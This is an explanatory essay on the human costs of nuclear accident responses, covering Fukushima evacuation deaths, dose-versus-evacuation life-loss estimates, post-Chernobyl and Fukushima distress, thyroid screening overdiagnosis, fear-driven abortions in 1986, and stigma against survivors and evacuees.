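On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the plant's power, and three reactor cores suffered severe damage. UNSCEAR's *Levels and effects of radiation exposure due to the accident* (2020) gives the sequence of orders. Late on 11 March the government told everyone within 3 km to leave, and the next day it extended the order to 20 km. On 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors, and on 25 March it advised them to leave voluntarily. It then extended the evacuation to places farther out where someone might receive more than 20 mSv within a year. Most people in those places left between April and June.

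The number of evacuees peaked at 164,865 in May 2012, according to Fukushima Prefecture. Tamura City's *福島県の復興状況について* (2026) reports that 22,625 people were still living away from home in May 2026.

Tanigawa, Hosoi and colleagues (2012), in *Loss of life after evacuation*, counted eight hospitals and 17 nursing facilities within 20 km of the plant. The worst known case is Futaba Hospital, 4.5 km from the plant. In *Abandoned at Futaba Hospital*, an investigation for the Japanese news site Tansa, Nakagawa (2021) reports that everyone there should have left on 12 March, but 227 people remained after the evacuation was supposedly complete. Rescuers needed five attempts to bring out all 431 patients and residents of the hospital and a nearby retirement home.

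The last 35 patients waited alone in an annex until 16 March. According to *Many Fukushima hospital patients died during botched rescue operation*, a news report on the government's inquiry, the officials overseeing the rescue had left without telling the army how many patients remained. Hospitals and shelters elsewhere were full and turned some evacuees away. One patient left at 12:35 a.m. on 16 March, went first to a contamination screening, and reached a hospital 15 hours after leaving. He received no intravenous fluids on the way and died of dehydration half an hour after arriving.

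By the end of that day 25 people from the two institutions had died, and Nakagawa counts another 20 deaths over the next three months. The hospital's figures are slightly higher.

### How officials count disaster-related deaths

The latest official count, the Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), lists 2,350 disaster-related deaths in Fukushima Prefecture up to the end of 2025. Of those who died, 2,112 were 66 or older. The 2,350 deaths make up more than half of the 4,181 that the prefecture attributes to the disaster as a whole.

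To count as disaster-related, a death must result from an injury that got worse after the disaster, or from an illness brought on by the physical strain of evacuation or similar hardship. It must also qualify under a 1973 law that provides condolence grants to bereaved families. The family applies to its municipality, which decides whether the disaster caused the death. In 2025, officials added two deaths to Fukushima's count, though both people had died in earlier years.

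The total is therefore built up from decisions about individuals. It can miss people whose families never applied, and it can include frail people who would have died soon anyway. Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) notes continuing problems with certification. Certification under the law also doesn't depend on whether anyone was afraid of radiation.

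The dates of the deaths are more informative. The table, based on the agency's figures, compares Fukushima with Miyagi and Iwate, the other two prefectures the tsunami hit hardest.

| Time of death | Fukushima | Miyagi | Iwate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 381 | 574 | 221 |
| Rest of the first year | 1,030 | 334 | 218 |
| After the first year | 939 | 24 | 33 |
| Total | 2,350 | 932 | 472 |

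In the first month, Miyagi had more of these deaths than Fukushima. After the first year, Fukushima had 939 and the other two prefectures had 57 between them. Municipalities may differ in how strictly they judge claims, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. *Risks and benefits of evacuation in TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station* (2022) blames disuse syndrome during the long evacuation. Disuse syndrome is the loss of strength and health that follows when old people stop moving about.

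### Deaths in the Minamisoma nursing homes

The best evidence on the early deaths comes from Minamisoma, a city partly inside the 20–30 km zone. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) draws on the records of 715 people who had lived in five of the city's eight nursing homes at some point since 2006. Of these, 328 were residents on the day of the earthquake, and 75 of them died during follow-up, which ended between August 2011 and February 2012.

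Before the earthquake, about 15 residents died per 100 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year). Afterwards the rate was about 40, or 2.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.5). At the old rate, about 28 of the 328 residents would have died in the same period, roughly 47 fewer than actually did.

In three of the homes, the death rate rose to between three and four times its earlier level. In another, which had 87 residents, it did not rise. Staff there had food, heating, suitable vehicles and government help, and they moved everyone once, to a place that continued their care. But these residents came from a rehabilitation home with its own medical service, so they may have been better able to survive the journey. A home for frailer people had similar support, but its death rate still nearly quadrupled.

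Longer journeys were no deadlier than shorter ones. The first move was about twice as dangerous as later ones, though this may be because the frailest residents died before they could move again. Three of the homes left on 19 March without government help and travelled about 300 km to places that weren't ready for them. Residents slept on thin floor mattresses and went without medical supplies for three days.

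Nomura and colleagues had no comparison group of residents who stayed, so they couldn't separate the effect of moving from the shock of the earthquake. In *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than...*, Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015) compared three of the Minamisoma homes, which had 191 residents and 184 staff, with two homes in the neighbouring city of Soma that had 198 residents and did not evacuate.

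In the 90 days after the disaster, the death rate rose about eightfold in the homes that evacuated and about two and a half times even in the homes that stayed.

### Days of life lost by moving and by staying

An evacuation kills old people within weeks, while radiation may cause a cancer decades later, so a count of deaths would treat very different losses of life as equal. Murakami and colleagues instead estimated how much each would reduce life expectancy. They measured the total in person-days, where one person losing ten days counts the same as ten people losing one day each.

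The residents who moved lost about 11,000 person-days. The Soma death rates imply that about 880 of these would have been lost without any evacuation. The loss from moving was then:

11,000 − 880 = 10,120 person-days

10,120 person-days ÷ 191 residents = about 53 days each

Now suppose the residents had stayed until 20 June, 90 days after the date on which the researchers assume they left. They would have received an extra 0.4 mSv each, at a cost of about 1.7 person-days for the whole group:

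1.7 person-days ÷ 191 residents = 0.009 days, or about 13 minutes each

The table gives the same calculation for larger doses and for the staff, most of whom were much younger and had more years in which a cancer could develop.

| Source of the loss | Average per resident | Average per staff member |
|---|---|---|
| Moving in March | 53 days | Not measured |
| Radiation from staying another 90 days | 13 minutes | 3.4 hours |
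| A dose of 20 mSv | 13 hours | 5 days |
| A dose of 100 mSv | 3 days | 29 days |

The researchers assumed no threshold and chose methods that would not understate the harm from radiation. So whether or not LNT is right, the evacuation, as carried out, shortened these residents' lives by far more than the radiation they avoided would have.

The study may overstate the loss from evacuation for two other reasons. It covered the three homes with the largest rises in mortality in the earlier study, leaving out the other two because of their location and type. The average loss across all five would have been smaller. Soma may also be too favourable a comparison, because Minamisoma was more cut off from supplies and residents who stayed there might have died at a higher rate than those in Soma. Still, these problems would have to be enormous to account for the difference between 53 days and 13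 minutes.

### How much relocation was justified

Permanently relocating healthy people needs a different test, because fewer of them die from the journey and more of the harm is lost money and homes. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, used the J-value, which weighs the cost of a safety measure against the life expectancy it adds. They concluded that it did not support the long-term relocation of 160,000 people after Fukushima. After Chernobyl, it supported relocating only 9% to 22% of the 335,000 people who were eventually moved.

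The University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident* reports that relocation from Chernobyl was worthwhile when staying would have shortened a person's life expectancy by at least nine months. Philip Thomas, who led the project, estimated in an article for PolicyBristol that evacuation from Fukushima added less than three months to life expectancy on average. In a separate cost-benefit study of Japan's countermeasures, Oka found that most cost more than 100 million yen (around a million dollars) for each year of life saved.

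These results apply to long absences. The Japan Times' *Fukushima evacuations were not worth the money, study says* (2016) reports that Thomas wanted a more careful assessment before any relocation of a year or longer, but thought a temporary evacuation could make sense. An article reprinted in Hazards Forum's *Managing the risks and consequences of a large polluting accident* makes no such distinction and says nobody should have left because of radiation. It attributes 1,121 deaths in three years to exhaustion, and says this exhaustion shortened evacuees' lives by more, on average, than staying would have.

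That last claim is doubtful as an average. For 1,121 deaths to cancel an average gain of three months among 160,000 people, each person who died would have to have lost about 36 years of life, and most of them were old. If each lost five years, the average loss across all 160,000 would be 13 days. The claim could therefore be true where leaving saved people only a few days of life, but not where it saved them months. An average also hides the very different reasons that a healthy young family and a bedridden patient of 90 had to stay or go.

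### What UNSCEAR found about radiation

UNSCEAR's chair said in 2021 that nobody had documented any harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation from the accident (UN Information Service, 2021). The committee also thinks any future cancers from the radiation are unlikely to be discernible. Doctors have found many more thyroid cancers in children than expected, which UNSCEAR attributes to very sensitive screening that detected abnormalities nobody would otherwise have noticed.

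"Not discernible" means that the increase would be too small to detect in health statistics. UNSCEAR says it does not mean there is no risk. Average first-year doses for adult evacuees ranged from less than 0.05 mSv to about 6 mSv, depending on where they were evacuated from. By the LNT formula, 6 mSv adds about one chance in 3,000 of cancer.

Those doses are low partly because people left. UNSCEAR estimates that evacuation spared adults in some places up to about 40 mSv, and spared infants' thyroids up to about 500 milligray. By the formula, 40 mSv would have added about a 1 in 450 chance of cancer. The lack of visible harm among evacuees therefore doesn't show that they would have been equally safe at home.

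### Did fear kill them?

Public fear helped to empty the Minamisoma nursing homes. No order required them to evacuate, but all of them did within two weeks. Murakami and colleagues attribute this to anxiety about radiation, the unstable reactors and a shortage of medicines. These reasons are hard to separate because the official instructions had disrupted clinics and deliveries. A manager with no fear of small doses might still have evacuated when the medicines ran out.

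Within 20 km, residents' fear mattered less because the government had ordered everyone out. The first orders were based on distance from the plant, which doesn't fit the charge by Siegel, Pennington and Sacks that officials acted out of fear of any exposure. Reactor buildings exploded on 12, 14 and 15 March, and most automatic radiation monitors in the prefecture had lost power or communications. Even an official who believed that 100 mSv was safe would have had good reason to move people away from reactors that might expose them to much larger doses.

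Dose limits became important later. The 20 mSv criterion of April 2011 was the lowest value in the band of 20 to 100 mSv that ICRP recommends for emergencies. GEPR (2012), a Japanese website on energy policy, urged the government to review its dose standards and help evacuees return, to limit a "secondary disaster". It argued that ICRP's standard assumed ordinary conditions and ignored the harm of making people live as refugees. That is a fair objection to applying the ordinary public limit of 1 mSv after an accident, but the 20 mSv criterion was meant for emergencies.

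Of Fukushima's 2,350 disaster-related deaths, 1,969 occurred after the first month, so rules that kept people away may have contributed to many of them. A higher radiation limit would have let some evacuees return sooner. Nobody knows how many lives this would have saved, because the first move had already weakened some of these people, and returning to a town without a hospital or shops is dangerous for frail people.

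Bad planning has the most direct evidence as a cause of the deaths. Patients at Futaba Hospital died after rescuers lost track of them and hospitals refused them, not because members of the public feared a millisievert of radiation. The Japan Times' *3/11 deaths that were preventable* (2012) describes an early government review that linked 237 deaths in the prefecture to hospitals that stopped functioning, though the review allowed more than one cause for each death. In 2006, 54 of Fukushima's 59 municipalities reported having evacuation strategies, yet Nomura and colleagues found that some nursing homes evacuated without coordinating with the prefecture.

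The earthquake and tsunami account for a smaller share, at least in the nursing homes. In the Soma comparison, the disaster itself accounts for about 8% of the life lost there. No similar estimate exists for the whole prefecture, but Miyagi's 574 deaths in the first month show that a disaster can kill many people afterwards even without a nuclear evacuation.

Fear of radiation was therefore one of several causes. It helped to start the nursing-home evacuations, and poor care during and after the journey made them deadly. The evidence that the no-safe-dose message caused these deaths is much weaker, because a government unaware of LNT would probably still have evacuated the area around three failing reactors.

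### The hindsight objection

Officials in March 2011 did not know how much radioactive material the reactors would release. Murakami and colleagues accept this and say they do not mean to call the homes' decisions inappropriate. Nobody knew whether engineers would regain control of the plant, and the doses in the worked example come from measurements that people made later. If the release had been far larger, staying might have been the mistake. (Officials did have forecasts of where the fallout might drift, which they withheld from the public.)

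The objection that officials were uncertain about the release is strong for the first days but weaker later. By June they had surveyed the contaminated areas and could estimate the doses people would receive if they returned. About 70% of Fukushima's disaster-related deaths happened after 11 June. Uncertainty also does not excuse the lack of drips, beds and lists of patients, which an evacuation plan would need whatever the size of the release.

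### A better plan for the frail

A better plan would have treated moving a frail person as a medical risk. Where the likely dose was small, as in Minamisoma, residents could have stayed indoors while the government brought in food, fuel, medicines and relief staff. They could then have moved once, with medical escorts, to places that had their beds and records ready. The army moved hospital patients out of the same 20–30 km zone with no reported deaths, so a safer evacuation was possible even in those weeks.

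Murakami and colleagues could not estimate how many people would have died in a planned evacuation in June. But if residents and staff had waited until then, radiation would have shortened their lives by only about 27 person-days in total. If better preparation had prevented 1% of the life expectancy lost in the March evacuation, it would have saved about 100 person-days.

Futaba Hospital, 4.5 km from the reactors, was a harder case. Staying for weeks might have exposed patients and rescuers to a dangerous release, so the patients probably had to leave. They needed vehicles suited to bedridden people, treatment on the way and a hospital that had agreed to take them. Screening for contamination could have waited until they had been given fluids.

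Residents who stay also need staff to look after them. In the 90-day example, staff would bear about 26 of the 27 person-days lost to radiation, while residents would get nearly all the benefit. The risk to each worker is small, but planners who rely on workers accepting it should ask for volunteers, rotate them and provide for their families, some of whom will be leaving.

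## Distress, ended pregnancies and refused care

Better planning can prevent evacuation deaths, but it does less for people who believe that radiation has already harmed them or their children. They can stay anxious for years, end a wanted pregnancy or avoid a scan, even when the dose is tiny. But many of those who believed this after Chernobyl and Fukushima had also lost homes and jobs, so fear may not be the only cause of their distress.

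### Mental health after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, concluded in 2005 that damage to mental health was the largest public health problem the accident had caused. In the studies it reviewed, exposed people had about twice as much anxiety as unexposed people. They were also three to four times as likely to report poor health or physical symptoms that doctors could not explain.

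Such comparisons depend on who the unexposed people are. In *Subjective health legacy of the Chornobyl accident*, Bromet, Taormina and colleagues (2009) compared three groups of 19-year-olds in Kyiv who had been infants or in the womb in 1986: 262 evacuees from contaminated areas near the plant, 261 of their classmates and 325 other young people. Comparing evacuees with classmates removes some differences unrelated to Chernobyl, because classmates grow up in similar surroundings. The evacuees rated their own health worse than the others did, but physical examinations and blood tests did not show that they were sicker. The study can't separate the effects of fear of radiation from those of being uprooted, because the evacuees had experienced both.

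Studies of people who emigrated to Israel help a little here because everyone in them had left home. *Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima*, a review covering these emigrants and nuclear workers, reports that studies done more than six years after the accident found that depression had eased. But exposed people still had more anxiety, post-traumatic stress and physical symptoms of distress. A much later study of Estonian health records found no significant change in diagnoses of depression, stress reactions, headaches or sleep disorders.

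Those findings can both be right. Health records include only people who saw a doctor, and Bolt, Helming and Tintle (2018) note in *The Associations between Self-Reported Exposure to the Chernobyl Nuclear Disaster Zone* that the distress in earlier studies was often too mild to count as a disorder.

Poverty is harder to rule out. Contis and Foley (2015), in *Depression, Suicide Ideation, and Thyroid Tumors Among Ukrainian Adolescents*, describe how relocated Ukrainian families lost their homes, farms and jobs a few years before the Soviet Union collapsed. *Reproductive Effects of Exposure to Low-Dose Ionizing Radiation* likewise reports high rates of anxiety and depression among women in contaminated regions, where economic losses added to worry about health. Because the collapse impoverished people all over Ukraine, comparing one group of Ukrainians with another accounts for much of its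 effect, but not for the relocated families' additional losses.

### Distress among Fukushima evacuees

Since the 2011 accident, the Fukushima Health Management Survey has sent evacuees questionnaires about their mental health. One part, the K6, has six questions, none of which mentions radiation. They ask how often in the past 30 days the person felt nervous, hopeless, restless, worthless, too depressed to cheer up, or that everything was an effort. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, and a total of 13 or more suggests a severe mental illness.

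*Psychological distress of residents in Kawauchi village, Fukushima Prefecture after the accident* reports that 14.6% of adults scored above the cut-off for distress on the K6 scale about ten months after the accident, compared with around 3% in normal times. On a separate scale, 21.6% scored above the cut-off for post-traumatic symptoms, a proportion similar to that among rescue and clean-up workers after the September 11 attacks. By 2015 the share with a high K6 score had fallen to about 7%, still more than twice the normal level.

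Suzuki, Yabe and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological distress and the perception of radiation risks*, analysed 59,807 replies from the 180,604 evacuees who had received a questionnaire, so two thirds are missing from the results. Severe distress was most strongly linked to the belief that radiation would harm descendants, an effect nobody has ever detected in humans. People who thought such harm very likely had 2.2 times the odds of severe distress. The figure was 1.6 for those who expected immediate harm to health and 1.5 for those who expected delayed harm, such as cancer.

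These links remained after the researchers allowed for education, past mental illness, and changes in jobs and living conditions, so the loss of a home or job probably doesn't fully explain them. But everyone answered both sets of questions at the same time, and depressed people tend to expect the worst. Some may have feared radiation because they were depressed, rather than the other way round.

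*Disaster Resilience Reduces Radiation-Related Anxiety Among Affected People*, a survey ten years after the accident, measured anxiety about radiation by asking people how strongly they agreed with seven statements. Four are about illness, inherited effects and news of the plant. The other three are about facing discrimination, hiding where one lives and disagreeing with relatives about radiation. Someone who thought the doses were harmless could agree with all three, so a high score partly measures trouble with other people.

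### Thyroid screening

The Fukushima survey also offered thyroid ultrasound scans to everyone who had been 18 or under at the time of the accident, partly to reassure families. In the first round, doctors scanned about 300,000 young people and found 116 confirmed or suspected cancers. The epidemiologist Toshihide Tsuda argued in 2015 that the rate was about 30 times the national one and that screening could not explain such a large excess. UNSCEAR attributes the extra cases to the sensitivity of the scans.

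The national rate is a poor baseline, because it mostly counts people who went to a doctor with symptoms. Ultrasound also finds small tumours that might never have caused symptoms. In South Korea, which had no reactor accident, widespread screening raised the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, while deaths from the disease hardly changed. The Korean patients were mostly adults, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that screening can greatly increase diagnoses.

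Radiation can cause thyroid cancer in children. After Chernobyl, several thousand people who had been exposed when young developed it, many after drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. Their thyroids had generally received much larger doses than those of children in Fukushima. Screening probably explains most of the Fukushima cases, but that doesn't rule out radiation as the cause of some.

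Finding a harmless tumour is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery, lifelong medication and the belief that the accident gave a child cancer. The scans also found small cysts or nodules in nearly half of the young people. Doctors later found them at least as often in children in three distant prefectures, but by then many Fukushima parents had already received their results. In 2018 an expert group convened by the World Health Organization's cancer agency advised against screening whole populations after a nuclear accident. It suggested considering long-term monitoring for people whose thyroids had received high doses in the womb or in childhood.

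Supporters of the programme answer that ending it would look like hiding the evidence, and that some families want to know. Those are good reasons to keep scans available to people who understand the risk of overdiagnosis, but weaker reasons to scan children routinely at school.

Other tests have reassured people more easily. After Chernobyl, several Australian hospitals offered scans or blood and urine tests to travellers returning from Eastern Europe. Ivor Surveyor, a nuclear medicine specialist quoted in SNM Newsline's *Lessons of Chernobyl* (1987), knew of no case in which these tests detected radioactivity above background. Those travellers were likely to get a clear result, whereas an ultrasound scan finds something in about half of healthy children.

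### Pregnancies ended in 1986

People hundreds of miles from Chernobyl, who had lost neither homes nor jobs, also worried about exposure. The clearest case is Greece, where births fell sharply in January 1987. Trichopoulos, Zavitsanos and colleagues used such data in *The victims of chernobyl in Greece* (1987) to estimate that women had ended about 2,500 otherwise wanted pregnancies. *Increase in Induced Abortions in Europe*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, gives the share ended as 23% of early pregnancies in May 1986.

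The Chernobyl accident gave people in Greece less than 1 mSv, according to *Psychological Effects*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Specialists do not expect malformations below about 100 mSv. The cancer risk was no reason to end these pregnancies either. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, 1 mSv adds only about one chance in 18,000 of cancer, and even several times that would be a small risk. Many Greek obstetricians at first thought that ending a pregnancy was prudent, or could not resist anxious patients, so doctors' mistakes caused some of the harm.

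The Greek estimate of abortions is uncertain because it is based on missing births. Most babies born in January 1987 were conceived between about 10 April and 10 May. The accident happened on 26 April, so some of the births may be missing because couples put off conceiving.

Italian couples postponed having children. *Reduction of births in Italy after the Chernobyl accident* (1990) reports that the birth rate dropped by 7.2% in February 1987, about nine months after the alarm. Births then rose by 4.8% between April and June, and the total for the half-year was 264,241, against an expected 263,659. Abortions increased in Campania by 12.7% in June 1986 and by 4.3% in August. They increased in Lombardy by 1.6% in June and 3.4% in July, but did not increase in Lazio.

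The Japanese ministry's summary gives a higher estimate for Italy of 28 to 52 unnecessary abortions a day for five months, or roughly 4,000 to 8,000 in total. Italy recorded about 200,000 abortions a year at the time, or 550 a day, so the estimate implies a national increase of 5% to 10% over those months. That looks too high, because of the regional increases, only Campania's in June was that large.

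*Legally induced abortions in Denmark after Chernobyl* (1991) reports that the Danish abortion rate rose in the months after the accident, especially in regions where measured radiation had increased most. It reports that almost no birth defects were expected at these doses and concludes that public debate and anxiety ended more pregnancies than the radiation did. According to the ministry's summary, the Danish increase was slight.

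The Swedish evidence is weaker still. *Pregnancy Outcome in Sweden After the Chernobyl Accident* (Ericson and Kallen, 1994) reports fewer conceptions and only a "possible increase" in abortions in the autumn of 1986. Most women who had an abortion that autumn would have become pregnant after the accident, so panic in May can't easily explain any increase. The ministry lists no increase for Sweden, Norway or Hungary.

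Melikhova (2013), in *Changes in Induced Abortion Statistics in 1986*, rejects the idea that fear of Chernobyl raised abortion rates. Of 15 affected European countries, only Greece and Slovakia had a significant rise in 1986, and Melikhova points out that both legalised abortion that year. Belarus and Ukraine, which are much closer to the reactor, had no significant rise.

Legalisation could increase the number of registered abortions, but the Greek researchers counted births. Annual totals can also hide an increase that lasted a few weeks. Melikhova's figures are therefore consistent with a few thousand abortions caused by fear, most of them in Greece and Italy, but not with a mass reaction across Europe.

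### Where "100,000 to 200,000" came from

People still cite a far larger number. It appeared in June 1987, four months before the Greek study, when SNM Newsline, the news section of an American nuclear medicine journal, reported that 100,000 to 200,000 wanted pregnancies "were aborted in Western Europe" because doctors had wrongly advised their patients. The article credited the estimate to the International Atomic Energy Agency but cited no document and gave no method or list of countries. VICE later quoted the article in *why hundreds of thousands of women ended their pregnancies after chernobyl*, a headline that makes the number sound larger.

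The estimate of 2,500 for Greece and the highest estimate for Italy add up to about 10,500 extra abortions, roughly a tenth of the range's lower end of 100,000. Denmark's slight increase would add little. The total could reach 100,000 only if other Western European countries had about 90,000 extra abortions between them. That should have appeared in their annual statistics, but Melikhova found no such increase.

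The number is almost certainly wrong. The article's claim that doctors were confused had better support, since several European specialists said that obstetricians had phoned to ask whether to recommend abortions.

### Flight and stress at Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island comes closer to showing the effects of fear alone, because the people who left soon returned to their homes and jobs. Pennsylvania's governor had advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of the plant to leave, a few thousand people in all. A telephone survey for the NRC estimated that about 144,000 people within 15 miles left. No dangerous radiation escaped, but residents didn't know that at the time and had heard conflicting reports about a damaged reactor, so they could have left for a few days without fearing small doses.

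Some of the distress lasted longer. Evelyn Bromet, who later led the Kyiv study, compared mothers of young children near Three Mile Island with mothers of young children near another Pennsylvania nuclear plant. Those near Three Mile Island had more episodes of clinical anxiety and depression in the year after the accident. Living near a reactor can't explain the difference, because both groups did. Fear of radiation might explain part of it, and so might confusing official statements.

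The accident damaged one of the plant's two reactors, and the owner wanted to restart the other. People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), a group of local residents, argued that a restart would cause severe psychological harm and damage their communities. It asked the NRC to study this under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess how their decisions affect the environment. The NRC declined, but in 1982 the U.S. Court of Appeals ruled in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the act did cover psychological health.

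The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 1983, in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy*. It accepted that health includes psychological health, and it did not deny that residents might suffer. But it held that the act covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. Restarting the reactor would create a risk of an accident, and residents' perception of that risk would cause their distress. The court reasoned that a risk is not a physical change, so the chain of causes was too long.

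Justice William Rehnquist also gave a practical reason in his opinion. Agencies would struggle to distinguish people made ill by fear of a project from people made ill by dislike of it, and neighbours of a planned jail could make the same claim. This is a serious difficulty because, if fear counted, opponents could delay any project by showing that people were frightened, whether or not the danger was real. Still, the result was odd, because the NRC had to consider extra fog from the plant's cooling towers but not depression among the people living beside them.

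### Patients who refuse scans

Doctors have complained for decades that fear of radiation keeps patients from tests or treatment they need. Edward Teller told nuclear medicine specialists in 1960 that his mother had almost prevented his sister's treatment with radioactive iodine. Robert Henkin, a doctor in Illinois, wrote in 1986 that he increasingly heard from patients who refused a scan because they would rather have heart disease than cancer. In West Germany, Peter Pfannenstiel noticed a drop in referrals for nuclear scans just after Chernobyl.

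All three accounts come from SNM Newsline, whose readers made their living from such tests and had reason to notice refusals. None includes the number of patients or what happened to them. In the Canadian telephone surveys, 15% of respondents had declined an X-ray at some point, but the surveys don't show how many of them became ill as a result.

Refusing a scan harms a patient who then goes without a diagnosis or has a worse test. Some of Pfannenstiel's patients and colleagues asked for ultrasound instead, which works just as well for certain conditions. Letty Lutzker, a doctor in Brooklyn, objected that specialists encouraged exaggerated fears by advertising a test's lower dose as an advantage. But choosing the lower dose is sensible under LNT if two tests are equally good.

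Emil Ogris, a doctor in Vienna, reported that Austrian physicians were giving up radioimmunoassays, which use a radioactive marker to measure substances in blood, simply because the alternatives involved no radiation. The marker is added to the blood sample in a laboratory and the patient receives no dose, so LNT can't justify avoiding the test for the patient's sake.

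## Stigma against exposed people, places and products

Fear of radiation affects how people treat survivors, the towns they come from and the food they produce. Stigma is a lasting mark that makes others shun a person, place or product because of its link to a hazard. Slovic, Layman and colleagues, in *Perceived Risk, Stigma, and Potential Economic Impacts*, trace the word to the brands that ancient Greeks put on slaves and criminals.

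### Stigma or ordinary caution

Japan's limit for radioactive caesium in most foods is 100 becquerels per kilogram. Suppose a shopper passes over Fukushima peaches measured at 10 becquerels per kilogram and buys peaches from another region instead. Eating ten kilograms of the Fukushima peaches would give a dose of about 0.0013 mSv, which by the LNT formula adds about one chance in 14 million of cancer.

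If peaches from Fukushima and peaches from elsewhere cost the same and taste equally good, a shopper who accepts LNT has a tiny reason to choose the ones from elsewhere. That reason doesn't justify paying twice as much, and it hardly applies to Fukushima peaches with no detectable caesium. A shopper who believes the measurement but still refuses those peaches is reacting to the word "Fukushima", which is stigma.

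There is less room for caution about people, who can't pass on a past dose or dust they have already washed off.

### Marriage and work after Hiroshima

In a 2005 survey of 13,000 atomic bomb survivors by the *Asahi* newspaper, nearly a fifth said they had faced discrimination, mainly in finding a spouse but also in looking for work. Reuters' *Discrimination still haunts Japan's Nobel-winning A-bomb survivors* (2024) cites the survey and describes the experience of Kunihiko Sakuma, who was nine months old when the bomb destroyed Hiroshima. He grew up hearing rumours that survivors carried diseases and might have tainted children, and when he moved to Tokyo, his girlfriend's mother disapproved of him. He later went home and married a woman whose parents had survived the bomb.

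Survivors can't always know why an employer or a family turned them down. Shimizutani and Yamada (2018), in *Long-term Consequences of the Atomic Bombing in Hiroshima*, compared what happened to people instead of asking whether they had met prejudice. Their random sample of Hiroshima residents aged 50 to 75 included 297 survivors or children of survivors and 356 other people. The two groups were about equally likely to have married, but they had different spouses:

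| | Share whose spouse was a survivor or a survivor's child |
|---|---|
| Men who were survivors or survivors' children | 61% |
| Other men | 45% |
| Women who were survivors or survivors' children | 55% |
| Other women | 39% |

Survivors and their children were also more likely to have worked in firms with fewer than ten employees, by about 15 percentage points for men and 18 for women.

Shimizutani and Yamada see the marriages as suggestive evidence of discrimination, but family background could also explain them. Survivors and their children were more likely to have inherited their homes, so more of them may have come from long-settled local families, who might run small businesses and marry people they grew up with. The sample also leaves out survivors who moved away to hide their past.

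The Daily Yomiuri's *Elderly A-Bomb Victims Still Suffering* (2006) reports that 22% of elderly atomic bomb survivors living alone had given up on marriage because of fear of discrimination and their own anxieties. In a 2010 survey described in Global Issues' *Social Fallout of Atomic Bombings Hounds Survivors* (2010), 61% of the younger survivors, by then in their 60s, said they had begun telling their stories only after 2005.

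Families who rejected survivors had some reason to fear cancer, since people who had received high doses did develop more of it. They more often feared that their grandchildren would be deformed, which the evidence did not support.

### The Lucky Dragon crew

The crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, the tuna boat caught in the Castle Bravo fallout, met the same prejudice in 1954. Ōishi Matashichi, one of the fishermen, writes in *The Day the Sun Rose in the West* that it drove him from his home town to Tokyo, where he tried to disappear into the crowd (Ōishi and Falk, 2011). A retired teacher told The Japan Times (2004) that people shunned the crew's families because they believed radiation was contagious. People also shunned fish from Yaizu, the boat's home port, and prices plunged.

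Avoiding the fish was more reasonable than avoiding the fishermen's families, since relatives who had stayed at home posed no danger to anyone. The boat had brought contaminated tuna ashore, inspectors were finding more on other boats, and shoppers had no way to check whether their fish was safe.

### Bullying of Fukushima evacuees

After the 2011 accident, families who left Fukushima reported that classmates were bullying their children. Wilson and Funakoshi (2017), in *Japanese school children who survived Fukushima meltdown*, report that the bullying has been compared to the treatment of atomic bomb survivors. Japan's education ministry investigated after one such case in Yokohama became national news. According to The Japan Times (2017), it found 129 cases in the school year that had just ended and 70 from earlier years, among about 11,800 evacuated children. The Mainichi's *Survey on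 Fukushima-linked bullying reveals hundreds more cases* (2017) gives a higher total, apparently because it counts the 129 twice. The same article reports that only 13 cases were clearly linked to the disaster. Some of the children in those cases were told to go back to Fukushima, or to stay away because they would contaminate others.

The 129 cases amount to 1.1% of the evacuated children, less than half the official rate of bullying for all Japanese schoolchildren, but schools probably miss most bullying. *Parental Recognition of Bullying and Associated Factors Among Children* (Oe, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) used questionnaires that the families of 2,616 evacuated children completed in 2012, 2013 and 2014. Each year about 5% answered "certainly true" when asked whether other children had picked on or bullied their child in the past six months, and another 15% answered "somewhat true". Studies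 of Japanese children who had not been through a disaster have found similar rates.

If stigma caused much of the bullying, it should have been more common among children who had moved to other prefectures, where they stood out, than among those who stayed in Fukushima Prefecture. In 2013 it was (24% against 19%), but in the other two years the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. New pupils also get bullied for reasons unrelated to radiation. These figures give little sign that evacuated children were bullied more than others.

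Adults gave a darker picture. Asahi Shimbun's *60 percent say Fukushima evacuees bullied* (2017) reports a survey of 184 current and former evacuees, over 60% of whom had suffered, seen or heard of bullying or discrimination. Many more people hear of a case than are victims of one, so the 60% doesn't measure how many evacuees were discriminated against. Of the 147 who were still evacuees, 41% were reluctant to tell people around them that they were evacuees. Several of the published comments are about money. One woman's acquaintances had asked why she worked when she had compensation, and a man who bought goods in bulk heard, "Oh! An evacuee." Those remarks express envy, which doesn't require a belief that evacuees are contagious.

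### Goiânia, 1987

Places can carry a stigma too. In September 1987 two men looking for scrap metal took apart an abandoned cancer-treatment machine in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people. It contained caesium-137 powder that glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to see the powder, some took pieces home, and four people died.

*The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), a review by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reports that specialists screened about 112,000 people and found contamination on or in 249 of them, about one in 450. About 74% of those screened had come unprompted because they were afraid. Getting tested was ordinary caution, not stigma, because radioactive powder had spread through homes and a quick test could show who needed treatment.

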